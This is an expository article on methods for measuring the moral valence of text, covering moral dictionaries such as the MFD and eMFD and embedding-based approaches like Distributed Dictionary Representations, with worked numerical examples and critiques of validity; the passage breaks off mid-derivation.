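# Measuring moral valence in text with moral dictionaries and embeddings

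## What does it mean to measure the moral valence of a text?

Moral valence is how far a word or text presents something as morally good or bad. Psychologists and computer scientists estimate it automatically in collections of text too large for anyone to read, using two main methods. They either count words from a moral dictionary, which is a list of words sorted into moral categories, or convert words and sentences into vectors of numbers and examine where those vectors lie. Researchers have applied these methods to tweets, political speech and two centuries of printed books. The result is always a number, and researchers need to define carefully what it measures.

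Take two sentences:

> I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients.

> The rain came through the tent and soaked our sleeping bags.

Both sentences are unpleasant, but only the one about the medication reports a wrong. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked people to rate that sentence and others like it from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). It averaged about −8, while a sentence about donating a kidney to save a stranger averaged about +9. Someone rating the tent sentence would presumably put it near zero or ask what the question meant. Asking would be reasonable, because a zero on that scale could mean either that good and bad balance out or that morality doesn't come into it.

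### Three questions to ask of a text

Measuring the moral valence of a text involves three separate questions: whether the text is about morality at all, whether it presents its subject favourably or unfavourably, and which moral concern is involved, such as suffering or cheating. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, built a system for tracing moral attitudes through old books, with three tiers that follow this order. Human annotators can work in much the same way. For *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3,000 tweets in four languages, annotators first decided whether a tweet expressed any moral sentiment, and only then chose one to three moral categories for it.

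The answers can differ for the same text. Xie and colleagues give the example of "dessert", a pleasant word with no moral meaning. In the other collection, this tweet is labeled "harm", a vice category, although the writer is plainly against harm: "No one should suffer just because they're different." Trager and colleagues treat virtues and vices as separate categories partly for this reason, since a tweet that condemns harm may not express care. A program that only counts harm words will give this tweet a bad score, which correctly reflects the suffering it mentions but not the writer's attitude.

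Several neighbouring ideas need names of their own.

- *Moral relevance* is how far a word or text concerns morality, whichever way it points. "Theft" has it and "umbrella" doesn't.
- *Moral valence* is the direction, favourable for "kindness" and unfavourable for "cruelty".
- *General valence* is pleasantness, moral or not. It is high for "dessert" and low for "cancer".
- *Connotation* is the favourable or unfavourable association that a word carries besides what it describes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, contrast "innocent" with "naive": the meanings are close, but "naive" is a criticism.
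- *Approval* is a positive attitude that a speaker or a community has toward something, as distinct from a description of it. "Obedience" describes much the same behaviour whoever uses the word, but people differ over whether to admire it.

In practice these often overlap. Many moral words, such as "cruel", seem to describe and condemn at once (philosophers call them thick terms). People's ratings of pleasantness also don't separate moral words from other words. In the ratings that Jurafsky and Martin print, the virtue "courageous" has a general valence of 8.0, close to the 7.7 for "music", while "heartbreak" has 2.5.

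### Which moral concern? Moral Foundations Theory

To say which moral concern a text involves, a researcher needs a list of concerns, which usually comes from Moral Foundations Theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed its five foundations in 2004, after looking for concerns that turn up in moral codes around the world and that already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared the foundations to taste receptors, because cuisines differ enormously even though they all have to please the same tongue. The theory is descriptive, and Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) say in *Moral Foundations Theory* that they are not trying to settle who or what is morally right. In the table, the words of praise come from their chapter and the words of condemnation from Trager and colleagues, who call sanctity "purity".

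| Foundation | What people praise | What people condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Care | caring, kindness | harm, cruelty, indifference to suffering |
| Fairness | fairness, justice, trustworthiness | cheating, exploitation, dishonesty |
| Loyalty | loyalty, patriotism, self-sacrifice | betrayal, abandonment of one's group |
| Authority | obedience, deference | subversion, rebellion, disrespect |
| Sanctity | temperance, chastity, piety, cleanliness | degradation, defilement, obscenity |

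The list is contestable. Graham and colleagues, who proposed it, expected it to change within several years and admitted that they did not know how many foundations there are. In *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, an essay for Behavioral Scientist, Oliver Scott Curry argues that the list rests on no theory, so there is no way to tell from it what is missing. He finds no foundation for family, returning favours, bravery or property, and he derives seven moral domains of his own from the mathematics of cooperation. He adds that answers to the theory's questionnaire tend to form two clusters, care with fairness and loyalty with authority and purity, instead of the expected five.

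Other researchers arrive at different counts. *Remapping the foundations of morality* extracts seven foundations from the same questionnaire, with purity and loyalty each split in two, so its seven differ from Curry's. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, hold that all moral judgments share a single theme, perceived harm. In twelve studies, Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, found that people's assumptions about who is vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that Curry's alternative neglects disgust.

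If the list of foundations has no place for bravery, anyone scoring a text has to put praise for a brave rescue under another heading or under none. The theory also helped determine what counted as moral for Xie and colleagues, who took their examples of morally relevant words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list organised by the five foundations. The choice of foundations matters less when the question is only whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, since nobody in this dispute doubts that cruelty is bad.

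### Words as positions in a space

The vector methods start from the embedding, a vector of numbers that represents a word or a sentence and that a program learns from the contexts in which words occur. The thought behind it goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met it, but who learns that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard keep the same company. (It is sometimes called water spinach.)

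The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. A program goes through a large body of text, looks at the few words on either side of each occurrence of "cherry", and records how often every other word turns up there. The resulting list of counts is a vector for "cherry". Jurafsky and Martin give such counts from Wikipedia, and two context words, "pie" and "computer", are enough to draw a picture:

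| Word | Near "pie" | Near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is an arrow on a sheet of graph paper. The arrow for "cherry" runs almost exactly along the "pie" axis, and the other two run almost exactly along the "computer" axis. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows **v** and **w**:

cos(**v**, **w**) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (√(v₁² + v₂²) × √(w₁² + w₂²))

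For "digital" and "information" this gives (5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325) / (1,670.01 × 3,325.00), which rounds to 1.00. For "cherry" and "information" it gives about 0.006. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions, which is impossible with raw counts because they are never negative. The arrow for "information" is about twice as long as the arrow for "digital" because "information" occurs near "computer" about twice as often. Dividing by the lengths removes that difference, so a common word and a rare one can still count as similar. Real vectors have many more dimensions, which only adds terms to the formula.

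Most current methods learn word vectors instead of keeping the raw counts. A program such as word2vec starts by giving each word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. As it works through the text, it moves each word's vector closer to those of words that occur near it in the text and away from those of words drawn at random. Words with similar contexts still end up close together, but the individual numbers no longer have a clear interpretation. To get a moral score, a researcher can choose example words for good and for bad, then check which group a new word is nearer to.

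But words can be close for more than one reason. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment with the word "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With a window of two words on either side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools. With a window of five, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", which share a topic with Hogwarts but aren't schools. "Victim" may well lie near "murder" for the same reason, even though it doesn't imply blame. Opposites share topics too. Trager and colleagues found that tweets about loyalty tended to have similar vocabulary to tweets about betrayal, as did tweets about care and tweets about harm.

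Xie and colleagues found that embeddings were, if anything, better at separating virtues from vices than at detecting moral relevance, contrary to what one might expect. They removed dictionary words one at a time and used their simplest model to classify each from the remaining examples, with embeddings trained on a huge collection of English books. The model classified relevance correctly for 84% of the words and direction (virtue or vice) for 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result, but it doesn't show what information the model used to separate the virtues from the vices.

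### What would count as evidence?

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and researchers who work with text have adopted their vocabulary.

- *Convergent validity*: the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing.
- *Discriminant validity*: the measure does not pick up related things that it was not meant to measure.
- *Predictive validity*: the measure forecasts some outcome outside the data and labels used to test it.

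How strictly to apply these criteria is a matter of judgment. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), a review of 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text, gives full credit for predictive validity only when a score predicts something in the world, such as when a measure of polarization predicts later protest violence. It gives partial credit when a score predicts which Reddit forum a post came from.

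Discriminant validity is the hardest of the three for moral valence. Suppose a program gives "murder" a very low score. The score could reflect moral content, because murder is wrong. It could reflect general pleasantness, because murder is horrible in the way an earthquake is horrible. Or it could reflect the attitudes of the people who wrote the texts, who were against murder. All three are true of murder, so we can't tell from the score which one the program detected, and the same is true of most words anyone would think to test. Only a minority of words help distinguish the three. An "earthquake" is dreadful but involves no wrongdoing. "Self-sacrifice" is a virtue that few people would call pleasant. Graham and colleagues observe that "obedience" counts as a virtue among social conservatives in the United States but can be neutral or even a vice among social liberals, so its score may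 depend on whose writing went into the program.

Xie and colleagues compared their moral scores with people's ratings of pleasantness for more than 12,000 words and found a correlation of 0.43 (0.38 with embeddings from a smaller, American collection). They took this as a sign that the method works, because morally repulsive ideas should feel unpleasant, though they did not expect a perfect match. But a moderate correlation would also appear if the scores partly measured pleasantness, and the correlation alone cannot rule this out. Their choice of morally irrelevant words raises a similar concern, because they used the words that people had rated most neutral in pleasantness. A model that learns from this contrast may separate emotional words from bland ones, and so might classify "dessert" and "cancer" as morally relevant.

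People can keep different kinds of good apart when asked to. Cho and colleagues took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for the language model Qwen2.5 7B. The model gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a −3.77 for grammar. However, its moral ratings matched the human ones almost perfectly (0.97) and did not shift with the mistakes. The experiment is therefore not evidence that moral scores are contaminated, and it did not test pleasantness, which is much closer to morality than grammar is. But the grammar ratings suggest that it is risky to assume a system trained on text will separate two kinds of good merely because people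 do.

High accuracy on lists of virtues and vices doesn't show that a method measures moral valence rather than pleasantness. Most virtues are pleasant to think about and most vices are not, so a measure of pleasantness alone would probably sort such a list rather well. To distinguish the two, a test needs cases where they predict different scores, such as an unpleasant duty or an enjoyable wrong.

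## How do moral dictionaries score a text?

A program that scores a text with a moral dictionary looks up each word of the text in a list and turns the matches into a number, usually by dividing by a word count. In most cases it ignores how the words fit together, so the score depends almost entirely on which words are in the list and what labels or ratings they were given. Some researchers chose the words themselves. Others paid people to rate words, or had readers highlight passages in news articles and derived the word list from those passages.

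### The Moral Foundations Dictionary

The oldest of these lists, the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD), comes from a study of political differences in the United States. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) built it for *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, which compared, among other things, the moral vocabulary of liberal and conservative sermons. They took words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and kept those they thought best exemplified upholding or violating one of the five foundations.

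The list has 324 entries, of which 158 are whole words and 166 are stems (Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri, 2019, *MoralStrength*). A stem ends in an asterisk and matches any word that begins with the letters before it, so "abuse*" matches "abused" and "abusers". Each foundation has a virtue category, for words that support it, and a vice category, for words that violate it. Under care, "safe*" and "shield" are virtues, while "kill" and "ravage" are vices. An eleventh category holds general moral words that belong to no single foundation.

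To score a text, a researcher loads the list into Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists use to count words by category. For each category *c* the score is

score(*c*) = 100 × n(*c*) / N

where n(*c*) is the number of words in the text that match an entry in the category and N is the number of all words in the text. The output is a row of percentages. The theory's website, on its page of *other materials*, describes them as "the proportions of virtue and vice words for each foundation". None of these percentages is the moral valence of the text. A researcher who wants a single figure can subtract vice from virtue, but a zero would again be ambiguous.

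Here is a passage of 20 words, made up to cause trouble:

> A guard sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. He made a cruel joke about it. Coughing killed the joke.

Three of the words match the MFD.

| Word | Category in the MFD | What it does in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| guard | care, virtue | names the man's job |
| cruel | care, vice | condemns the joke |
| killed | care, vice | means "spoiled" |

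The passage scores 1/20, or 5%, for care virtue and 2/20, or 10%, for care vice. Subtracting vice from virtue gives −5 percentage points. The sign is right, but only one of the three matches should count. The program also misses the crime, because no entry in the MFD matches any word describing what the guard did. The sentence about counterfeit medication is nearly the same as the one that people rated as very wrong.

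If we delete that sentence, 11 words remain. Care virtue drops to zero and care vice rises to 2/11, or 18%, so the passage scores worse even though we removed the worst thing it describes. This happens because every unlisted word adds to the denominator, whatever it means.

One passage designed to make the MFD fail doesn't show how often it fails in practice. In a long text, the mistakes may be a small part of the total, and a researcher who compares thousands of texts may not mind if each contains a few figurative uses of "killed". Mistakes matter more when they are more common on one side of the comparison. Articles about prisons will use the word "guard" more often than articles about gardening, and will get a higher score for care virtue for that reason alone.

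### A longer list

Araque and colleagues complain that the MFD is short and includes words that hardly anyone uses, such as "homologous" and "apostasy". MFD 2.0, which Jeremy Frimer and others compiled with Graham and Haidt, addresses at least the first problem. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that it has 2,014 words, each in exactly one category. That is about 200 words per category, compared with about 32 in the original. The compilers looked for words close in meaning to hand-picked ones, and *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) classes the result as a manual extension. According to the documentation for the software package quanteda.dictionaries, *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023), the compilers recommend it over the first version. Provalis Research's *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0* reports that they also tested it on essays by more than 1,000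 people.

A longer list matches more moral words, but also more words that are moral only in some settings. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) gives sample entries from MFD 2.0, including "nurse" and "mother" under care and "police", "boss" and "father" under authority. A report that a nurse telephoned the police therefore scores on both foundations, even if nobody in it has done anything right or wrong. Words like these indicate what a text is about, which may be useful for detecting moral relevance, but they are weak evidence of praise or blame.

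The scoring formula stays the same in MFD 2.0, and every entry in a category still counts equally. For example, "discomfort" and "genocide" are both care words, and each adds one to the count.

### Words with ratings

Araque and colleagues built MoralStrength to record how strongly a word expresses a moral concern. They first replaced the stems of the MFD with words from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. For example, "traitor*" became "traitor", "traitorous", "traitorously" and "traitorousness". They then removed by hand the words that were unrelated but began with the same letters. This left 1,148 words, of which 996 belonged to a virtue or vice category and the rest to general morality.

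At least five people on a crowdsourcing site then rated each word. They read a description of a foundation and decided whether the word was relevant to it. If it was, they rated the word's general valence, how emotionally arousing it was, and finally its moral valence. The moral valence scale had nine points and ran from one end of the foundation to the other, for instance from harm to care, with 5 as neutral.

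Nobody had rated moral valence on such a fine scale before, so the researchers had no reference ratings for it and checked their raters on pleasantness instead. Each batch of 20 words included four with known pleasantness ratings from an earlier study. The researchers excluded anyone whose pleasantness ratings were too far from the earlier average on more than one of the four. This was a sensible way to catch people who clicked at random, but it could not catch someone who also rated pleasantness when asked for moral valence, because it tested only the pleasantness ratings.

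Raters tended to agree more on general valence than on moral valence. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, general valence ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, depending on the foundation, while moral valence ranged from 0.34 for fairness to 0.65 for care. The fairness figure was 0.17 before the researchers removed five raters who disagreed with the others and gave opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest" the same score. The gap between the scales is mildly reassuring, because raters who simply copied their pleasantness ratings would have agreed about equally well on both. But it also means that a word's moral rating, which may come from only five people, can depend a good deal on who they were.

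There is more than one way to get from these ratings to a score for a text. A program can count the words on each side of 5, which brings us back to word counting with a tidier list. It can also average the ratings of the listed words for each foundation:

average(*f*) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

Here r₁ to rₘ are the ratings of the m words in the text that belong to foundation *f*. A text with one word rated 9 and one word rated 1 averages 5, the same as a text with two neutral words. Araque and colleagues therefore also record the spread, median and maximum of the ratings, and pass all of these numbers to a classifier trained on tweets that experts had labeled. The classifier uses them to predict whether a tweet expresses a given moral concern. It does not measure how good or bad the tweet makes anything look.

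### Weights from highlighted news

To build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), researchers asked a large number of ordinary readers to mark the moral parts of news articles, then calculated the word list from their markings. The researchers thought that moral judgment is usually quick and intuitive, and that a few experts looking at isolated words were poorly placed to capture it. They also doubted that a word has one correct category that an expert could discover.

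The researchers selected 2,995 online articles published between November 2016 and January 2017 by ten outlets, including Breitbart, Reuters and The Huffington Post. They left out articles that contained no word from the original MFD, so the old list had some influence on the new one. They gave 1,010 of the articles to readers and kept the other 1,985 for testing. They recruited 854 people from the US general population, of whom 557 finished the task. Each reader received one moral foundation per article and used a digital highlighter to mark every portion of text that seemed to reflect it. After discarding very short highlights and some others, the researchers had 36,011 highlights from 991 articles.

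The weight of a word *w* for a foundation *f* is

p(*w*, *f*) = (times *w* fell inside a highlight for *f*) / (times readers assigned to *f* saw *w*)

If readers looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight would be 0.8. Every word gets a weight for each of the five foundations, so "rebellion" can count partly toward authority and partly toward loyalty. A word stayed in the dictionary if it appeared in at least five highlights for some foundation and if, for each foundation it was assigned to, readers looking for that foundation had seen it at least ten times. This left 3,270 words.

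These weights estimate how likely a word is to occur in a passage that readers connect with a moral concern, which isn't quite the same as how moral the word is. Suppose a reader highlights "masked men tortured the drivers". The program removes words like "the" and gives every other word in the phrase the same credit, so "drivers" gains as much as "tortured". *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* lists the words with the highest weights, and the care list includes "tortured", "cruel" and "killed" but also "pocket", "income" and "drivers". The first word in the authority list is "elect", perhaps partly because newspapers often wrote "president-elect" that winter.

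With enough highlights, words that readers mark only because they appear near moral words should lose weight, because readers will also see them in passages they leave unmarked. The minimum of ten viewings gives this little chance to happen. A word that readers saw ten times and highlighted five times gets a weight of 0.5, even if all five highlights come from different people marking the same sentence in one article.

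### Where the eMFD gets its virtues and vices

At this stage, the eMFD doesn't separate good from bad. A care weight covers both kindness and cruelty, because a reader assigned to care would highlight either. A later step adds the direction using VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner), a general sentiment tool that estimates how positive or negative a text sounds on a scale from −1 to +1. VADER doesn't distinguish moral good from other kinds of good.

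They ran VADER on every highlighted passage. For each word and each foundation, they then averaged the scores of the passages that contained the word:

s(*w*, *f*) = average VADER score of the highlights for *f* that contain *w*

A negative value places the word toward the vice side of the foundation, and a positive value toward the virtue side. The readers chose the passages, but the direction comes entirely from the sentiment tool.

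VADER can misjudge the moral valence of a passage. "Volunteers carried the injured children out of the burning hospital" describes a virtuous act in mostly unpleasant words. A reader looking for care would surely highlight it, and the highlight could then shift the score for "volunteers" toward vice. A reader looking for unfairness might well highlight "The swindler enjoyed a long and happy retirement", which VADER would probably score as positive. Averaging over many passages will hide some of these mistakes, and writers usually condemn things in unpleasant words, so the signs may be right for most words. But they would be right because moral and general valence usually go together, which is the assumption that a test of discriminant validity is supposed to check. A finding that eMFD sentiment follows the pleasantness of a text is therefore mainly evidence that VADER measures pleasantness.

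The dictionary also comes in a version with fixed categories for laboratory experiments, which often need clear examples of single foundations. This version assigns each word to the foundation for which it has the highest weight. VADER then scores each word on its own. Positive words become virtues, negative words become vices, and neutral words are dropped, which leaves only 689 words. A "virtue" in this version is therefore a word that readers connected with a foundation and that VADER scores as positive.

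In the MFD, researchers decided which words were virtues. In MoralStrength, raters answered a question about moral valence, though some may have answered a different one. The eMFD has much better evidence than its predecessors about which passages people find morally relevant, but no direct evidence about whether those passages are morally positive or negative.

### The same passage with weights

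To score a whole text with the eMFD, a program averages the weights of the words it recognises:

score(*f*) = Σ k(*w*) × p(*w*, *f*) / Σ k(*w*)

The sums run over the listed words that occur in the text, and k(*w*) is the number of times *w* occurs. Replacing p with s gives the sentiment score, so each text gets ten scores, five for relevance and five for sentiment.

Suppose the program recognises only "cruel" and "killed" in the passage about the guard. Both are among the highest-weighted care words in the eMFD, but the weights below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

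| Word | Care weight | Care sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| cruel | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| killed | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | −0.60 |

The spoiled joke contributed as much as the cruel one to the care score of 0.35 and the sentiment of −0.60, though these scores look like a confident reading of a passage about serious harm. Deleting the sentence about the medication changes neither score, since we assumed it contained no listed words and the formula ignores unlisted ones. That is better than the MFD, whose vice score went up after the deletion, but it is still an odd result because the deleted sentence described the only crime in the passage.

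Because each score is an average over the recognised words only, it does not reflect how many of them a text contains. If one 1,000-word article uses "cruel" once and another uses it 50 times, and neither contains any other listed word, both score 0.40 for care. A researcher who wants to know how much of an article concerns morality also needs the share of its words that are on the list, and even that is a rough guide when the list includes "income".

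Adding moral content can also lower the score. If the dictionary also listed "desperate", with a care weight of 0.05, the average for our passage would fall from 0.35 to 0.25, so mentioning the patients' suffering would make the passage score as less relevant to care.

### A dictionary for a different theory

All these lists take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, so they share its gaps. LibertyMFD fills one gap by adding a category for liberty. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, by Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), instead uses a different theory, morality as cooperation, which is coauthor Oliver Scott Curry's alternative to Moral Foundations Theory.

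Malik and colleagues also built their dictionary from crowd annotations instead of an expert list. They used the Moral Narrative Analyzer, the online platform where readers had highlighted articles for the eMFD. Their program, eMACDscore, applies the dictionary to new texts. They report that the dictionary outperformed earlier ones in most of ten validation analyses, on material that included news, journal entries, presidential speeches and films.

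Changing a dictionary's categories can change a score even when the method and the text stay the same. Curry's theory treats stealing a bicycle as a violation of property rights, while a dictionary based on moral foundations has to count it as a kind of cheating. This matters if a researcher wants to know which moral concerns a newspaper emphasises. Better categories do not help a program distinguish "killed a person" from "killed the joke", however, and every dictionary method that looks words up one at a time has this problem.

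### Negation, word sense and stems

The sentence "He was cruel" has three words, one of which the MFD lists as a care vice, so its care vice score is 33%. "He was not cruel" scores lower, at 25%, but only because "not" makes the sentence longer. The program still counts "cruel" as a vice. With the eMFD, "not" usually has no effect, because unlisted words don't enter the average.

More elaborate denials cause the same problem. "It is a lie that she was cruel" contains the word "cruel" but denies that she was. People defending someone against an accusation tend to repeat it, and so do newspapers reporting an acquittal.

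Word sense is harder to handle than negation, because a program can at least look for "not". Haidt ran into the problem in 2012 when he compared how often Democrats and Republicans used certain words in the United States Congress for *Which party owns which words?*, a post on his website. He had expected Republicans to say "authority" more often, but there was no difference. When he looked, the most recent uses were about "a leading authority of Islamic culture" and about powers that Congress had delegated to the government of Washington, D.C. Neither speaker was expressing deference, and Haidt remarked that such uses shouldn't really count.

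The choice of word also mattered. In the first version of the post, Haidt used "respect" as his second word for authority, and it leaned Democratic. A reader objected that liberals often call for respect for the dignity of individuals. Haidt tried "respect the rights", found that it was strongly Democratic, and replaced "respect" with "obedience", which leaned Republican as he had predicted. He had a good reason, since "obedience" has fewer unrelated meanings. But he made the change after seeing a result that went against his theory, which is a risky way to compile a dictionary because researchers are less likely to recheck a word that happens to give the expected result.

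Reading the words in context can correct these errors. Haidt recalls that in the sermon study, raw counts supported most of the predictions, and all of them held once the researchers counted only the cases that endorsed a foundation. But someone has to read the cases. The eMFD's software offers a partial substitute, a second scoring method that analyses the grammar of each sentence to identify who acts and who is acted upon. This method can distinguish "the guard robbed the patient" from "the patient robbed the guard". It still takes its weights from the same list, so a word used in an unusual sense gets the wrong weight.

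Stems can match unrelated words. Araque and colleagues found that "caste*", which belongs to authority, matches "caster sugar", and that "church*", which belongs to purity, matches "Churchill". Similarly, "safe*" counts "safecracker" as a virtue word. Whole-word entries avoid these matches but miss other forms of the same word. The MFD lists "ravage" and "shield" without an asterisk, so "ravaged" and "shielded" count only if they have their own entries. Araque and colleagues avoided both errors by listing base forms and removing the bad matches by hand, but a program must then reduce every word of a text to its base form before looking it up. Even a perfect list of forms would count "shield" as a virtue word in a sentence about a riot policeman hitting someone with a shield.

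These errors distort scores most in short texts. In a ten-word tweet, one mistaken match produces a score of 10%, and a tweet that describes a betrayal in everyday language will often contain no match. The eMFD's developers advise caution with headlines and tweets. *Morality is Non-Binary* identifies the ambiguity of language and the narrow range of listed words as the main limits of the approach. *Constructing Vec-tionaries to Extract Message Features from Texts* (2023) adds that a vocabulary developed for one purpose may not suit another.

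### Scoring 634 million articles

Despite these problems, dictionaries remain attractive because they take very little computation to apply. GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* describes how GDELT, which monitors news from around the world, computed eMFD scores for more than 634 million articles, in 65 languages, that it had monitored since 1 January 2017. The computation took 10 to 20 minutes for each year of news.

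The procedure fits into a single database query. The query converts each article to lowercase, strips punctuation, splits the text into single words, and keeps those that exactly match an entry in the eMFD. It then multiplies each matched word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the results, and divides by the number of matched words, as in the weighted formula above. It does not account for grammar, negation or word sense. An article with no listed words would be missing from the output rather than scored as zero, because the query keeps only articles with at least one match.

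GDELT calls the collection an experimental prototype and says that mistakes are inevitable. The eMFD exists only in English, so the query scored machine translations of articles in other languages, which the dictionary was never designed or calibrated for. If the machine translates a Turkish or Korean word as "kill" where a person would have written "cancel", the article's score includes the weight for "kill". GDELT says that it doesn't know how much such differences affect the scores.

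The published file contains only the averages, so users can't see whether a score comes from two matched words or two hundred. However, the GDELT Project also supplies the number of matches for articles it processes through its regular system. Users can divide that number by the article's length to measure the density of its moral vocabulary.

Averaging over so many articles mostly cancels out random mistakes, but not mistakes that lean the same way in every article of a certain kind. The weights in the backfile come from three months of English-language news around one American election, and the query applies them unchanged to several years of reporting from everywhere else. If "elect" is at the top of the authority list because of that winter's headlines, countries will appear more concerned with authority whenever they hold an election. Adding another 634 million articles would only make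 that pattern look more certain.

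## How do word embeddings find moral meaning beyond the listed words?

A dictionary program misses a guard's sale of counterfeit medication if no word for his crime is on its list. With embeddings, a program can also score unlisted words by how close their vectors are to those of listed words. "Counterfeit" occurs in some of the same contexts as the listed word "dishonest", so the two should have similar vectors, and the program can count "counterfeit" too.

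### From a word list to a point

Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR) is a simple method of this kind. It uses the moral dictionary's entries as seed words, which are examples that define a category. Its developers wanted to score tweets, which are often too short to contain any listed word. The method has three steps.

1. Add up the vectors of the seed words and scale the sum to a length of 1. The result is the category's centroid, **c**.
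2. Do the same with the words of the text to get a vector **t**.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between **c** and **t**. Since both have a length of 1, this is just c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … over all the dimensions.

This example uses invented vectors of two numbers each. The category is cheating, the seed words are "dishonest" and "unjust", and the text is "sold counterfeit medication".

| Word | Role | Vector |
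|---|---|---|
| dishonest | seed | (1.00, 0.00) |
| unjust | seed | (0.80, 0.60) |
| sold | text | (0.28, 0.96) |
| counterfeit | text | (0.96, 0.28) |
| medication | text | (0.00, 1.00) |

The seed vectors add up to (1.80, 0.60), which becomes (0.949, 0.316) when scaled to length 1. The text vectors add up to (1.24, 2.24), which scales to (0.484, 0.875). The score is 0.949 × 0.484 + 0.316 × 0.875, or 0.74. A word count would have given zero, because neither seed word occurs in the text.

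If we replace "counterfeit" with "herbal", and put "herbal" at (−0.28, 0.96), the score falls much lower, to 0.32. It still isn't zero, even though selling herbal medication has nothing to do with cheating. Every text gets some score for every category, so the researcher has to decide what counts as low.

Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2023), in *Moral rhetoric in discrete choice models*, compared the words of MFD 2.0 with tweets by 328 members of the European Parliament. They used a model that produces vectors for whole sentences, so that "right" gets a different vector in "human rights" than in "right-wing politics". As a check, they scored the 30 sentences of the moral foundations questionnaire, and 27 scored highest on the foundation they were written for. But the party groups all had nearly the same scores. Szép and colleagues suggest that political topics in general may resemble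 the moral word list to some degree. If so, a politician's loyalty score is hard to interpret without comparing it to other politicians' scores.

Averaging the seed words also helps with ambiguous words such as "authority", which gave Haidt trouble in congressional speeches. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, its nearest neighbours include "jurisdiction" and "government". DDR's developers averaged it with "obey", "respect" and "tradition", and the nearest words to the result were "obedience" and "deference". But averaging only makes the category clearer. If a text uses "authority" in the legal sense, the program still gives the word its usual vector.

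### Opposites that keep the same company

"Disrespect" is also close to "respect" in the Wikipedia embeddings. Almost any sentence that contains "honest" still makes sense with "dishonest" in its place, so the two words occur in similar contexts. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) gives an example from GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, where the words most similar to "small" include "tiny" and "little" but also "large" and "big".

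Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, measured how poorly standard embeddings separate synonyms from antonyms. They trained embeddings on about 14.5 billion words of web text and computed the cosine for 2,100 pairs of words, half of them synonyms and half antonyms. A randomly chosen synonym pair had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen antonym pair only 64% of the time for adjectives, 66% for nouns and 65% for verbs, where guessing would give 50%.

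A text close to the centroid for fairness is probably about fairness, but it may describe a lack of fairness. So closeness to a single centroid is better evidence of moral relevance than of moral valence.

One remedy is to tell the program which words are opposites. Nguyen and colleagues added synonyms and antonyms from reference works to the training, which raised the figures to between 0.72 and 0.90. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes counter-fitting, which adjusts finished embeddings by pushing antonyms apart and pulling synonyms together. Both methods need a list of opposites, and a general-purpose list can cause a new problem in measuring moral valence. WordNet gives "good" two antonyms, "bad" and "evil", so a correction that pushes "good" away from both does not distinguish an unpleasant thing from a wicked one.

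### From two points to a line

Another method is to subtract one pole from the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "honest" is (0.96, 0.28) and "dishonest" is (0.96, −0.28). They are close, with a cosine of 0.84, and even "trustworthy", at (0.80, 0.60), has a cosine of 0.60 with "dishonest". Subtracting "dishonest" from "honest" gives (0.00, 0.56), which removes the large first number that the two words share because they have the same topic. Along this new direction, "trustworthy" scores +0.60 and "fraudulent", at (0.80, −0.60), scores −0.60.

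Real vectors won't cancel so neatly, and the method works only if the embeddings contain some difference between the opposites. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that standard embeddings contain this difference to a certain extent.

In a well-known example from 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used a direction between words such as "he" and "she" to study the gender stereotypes that embeddings pick up from text. Researchers can also find a direction with principal component analysis, a statistical technique that identifies the line along which a set of vectors varies most.

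Subtracting two DDR scores gives the same result as measuring along a line. If **v** is the centroid of the virtue words and **u** the centroid of the vice words, then

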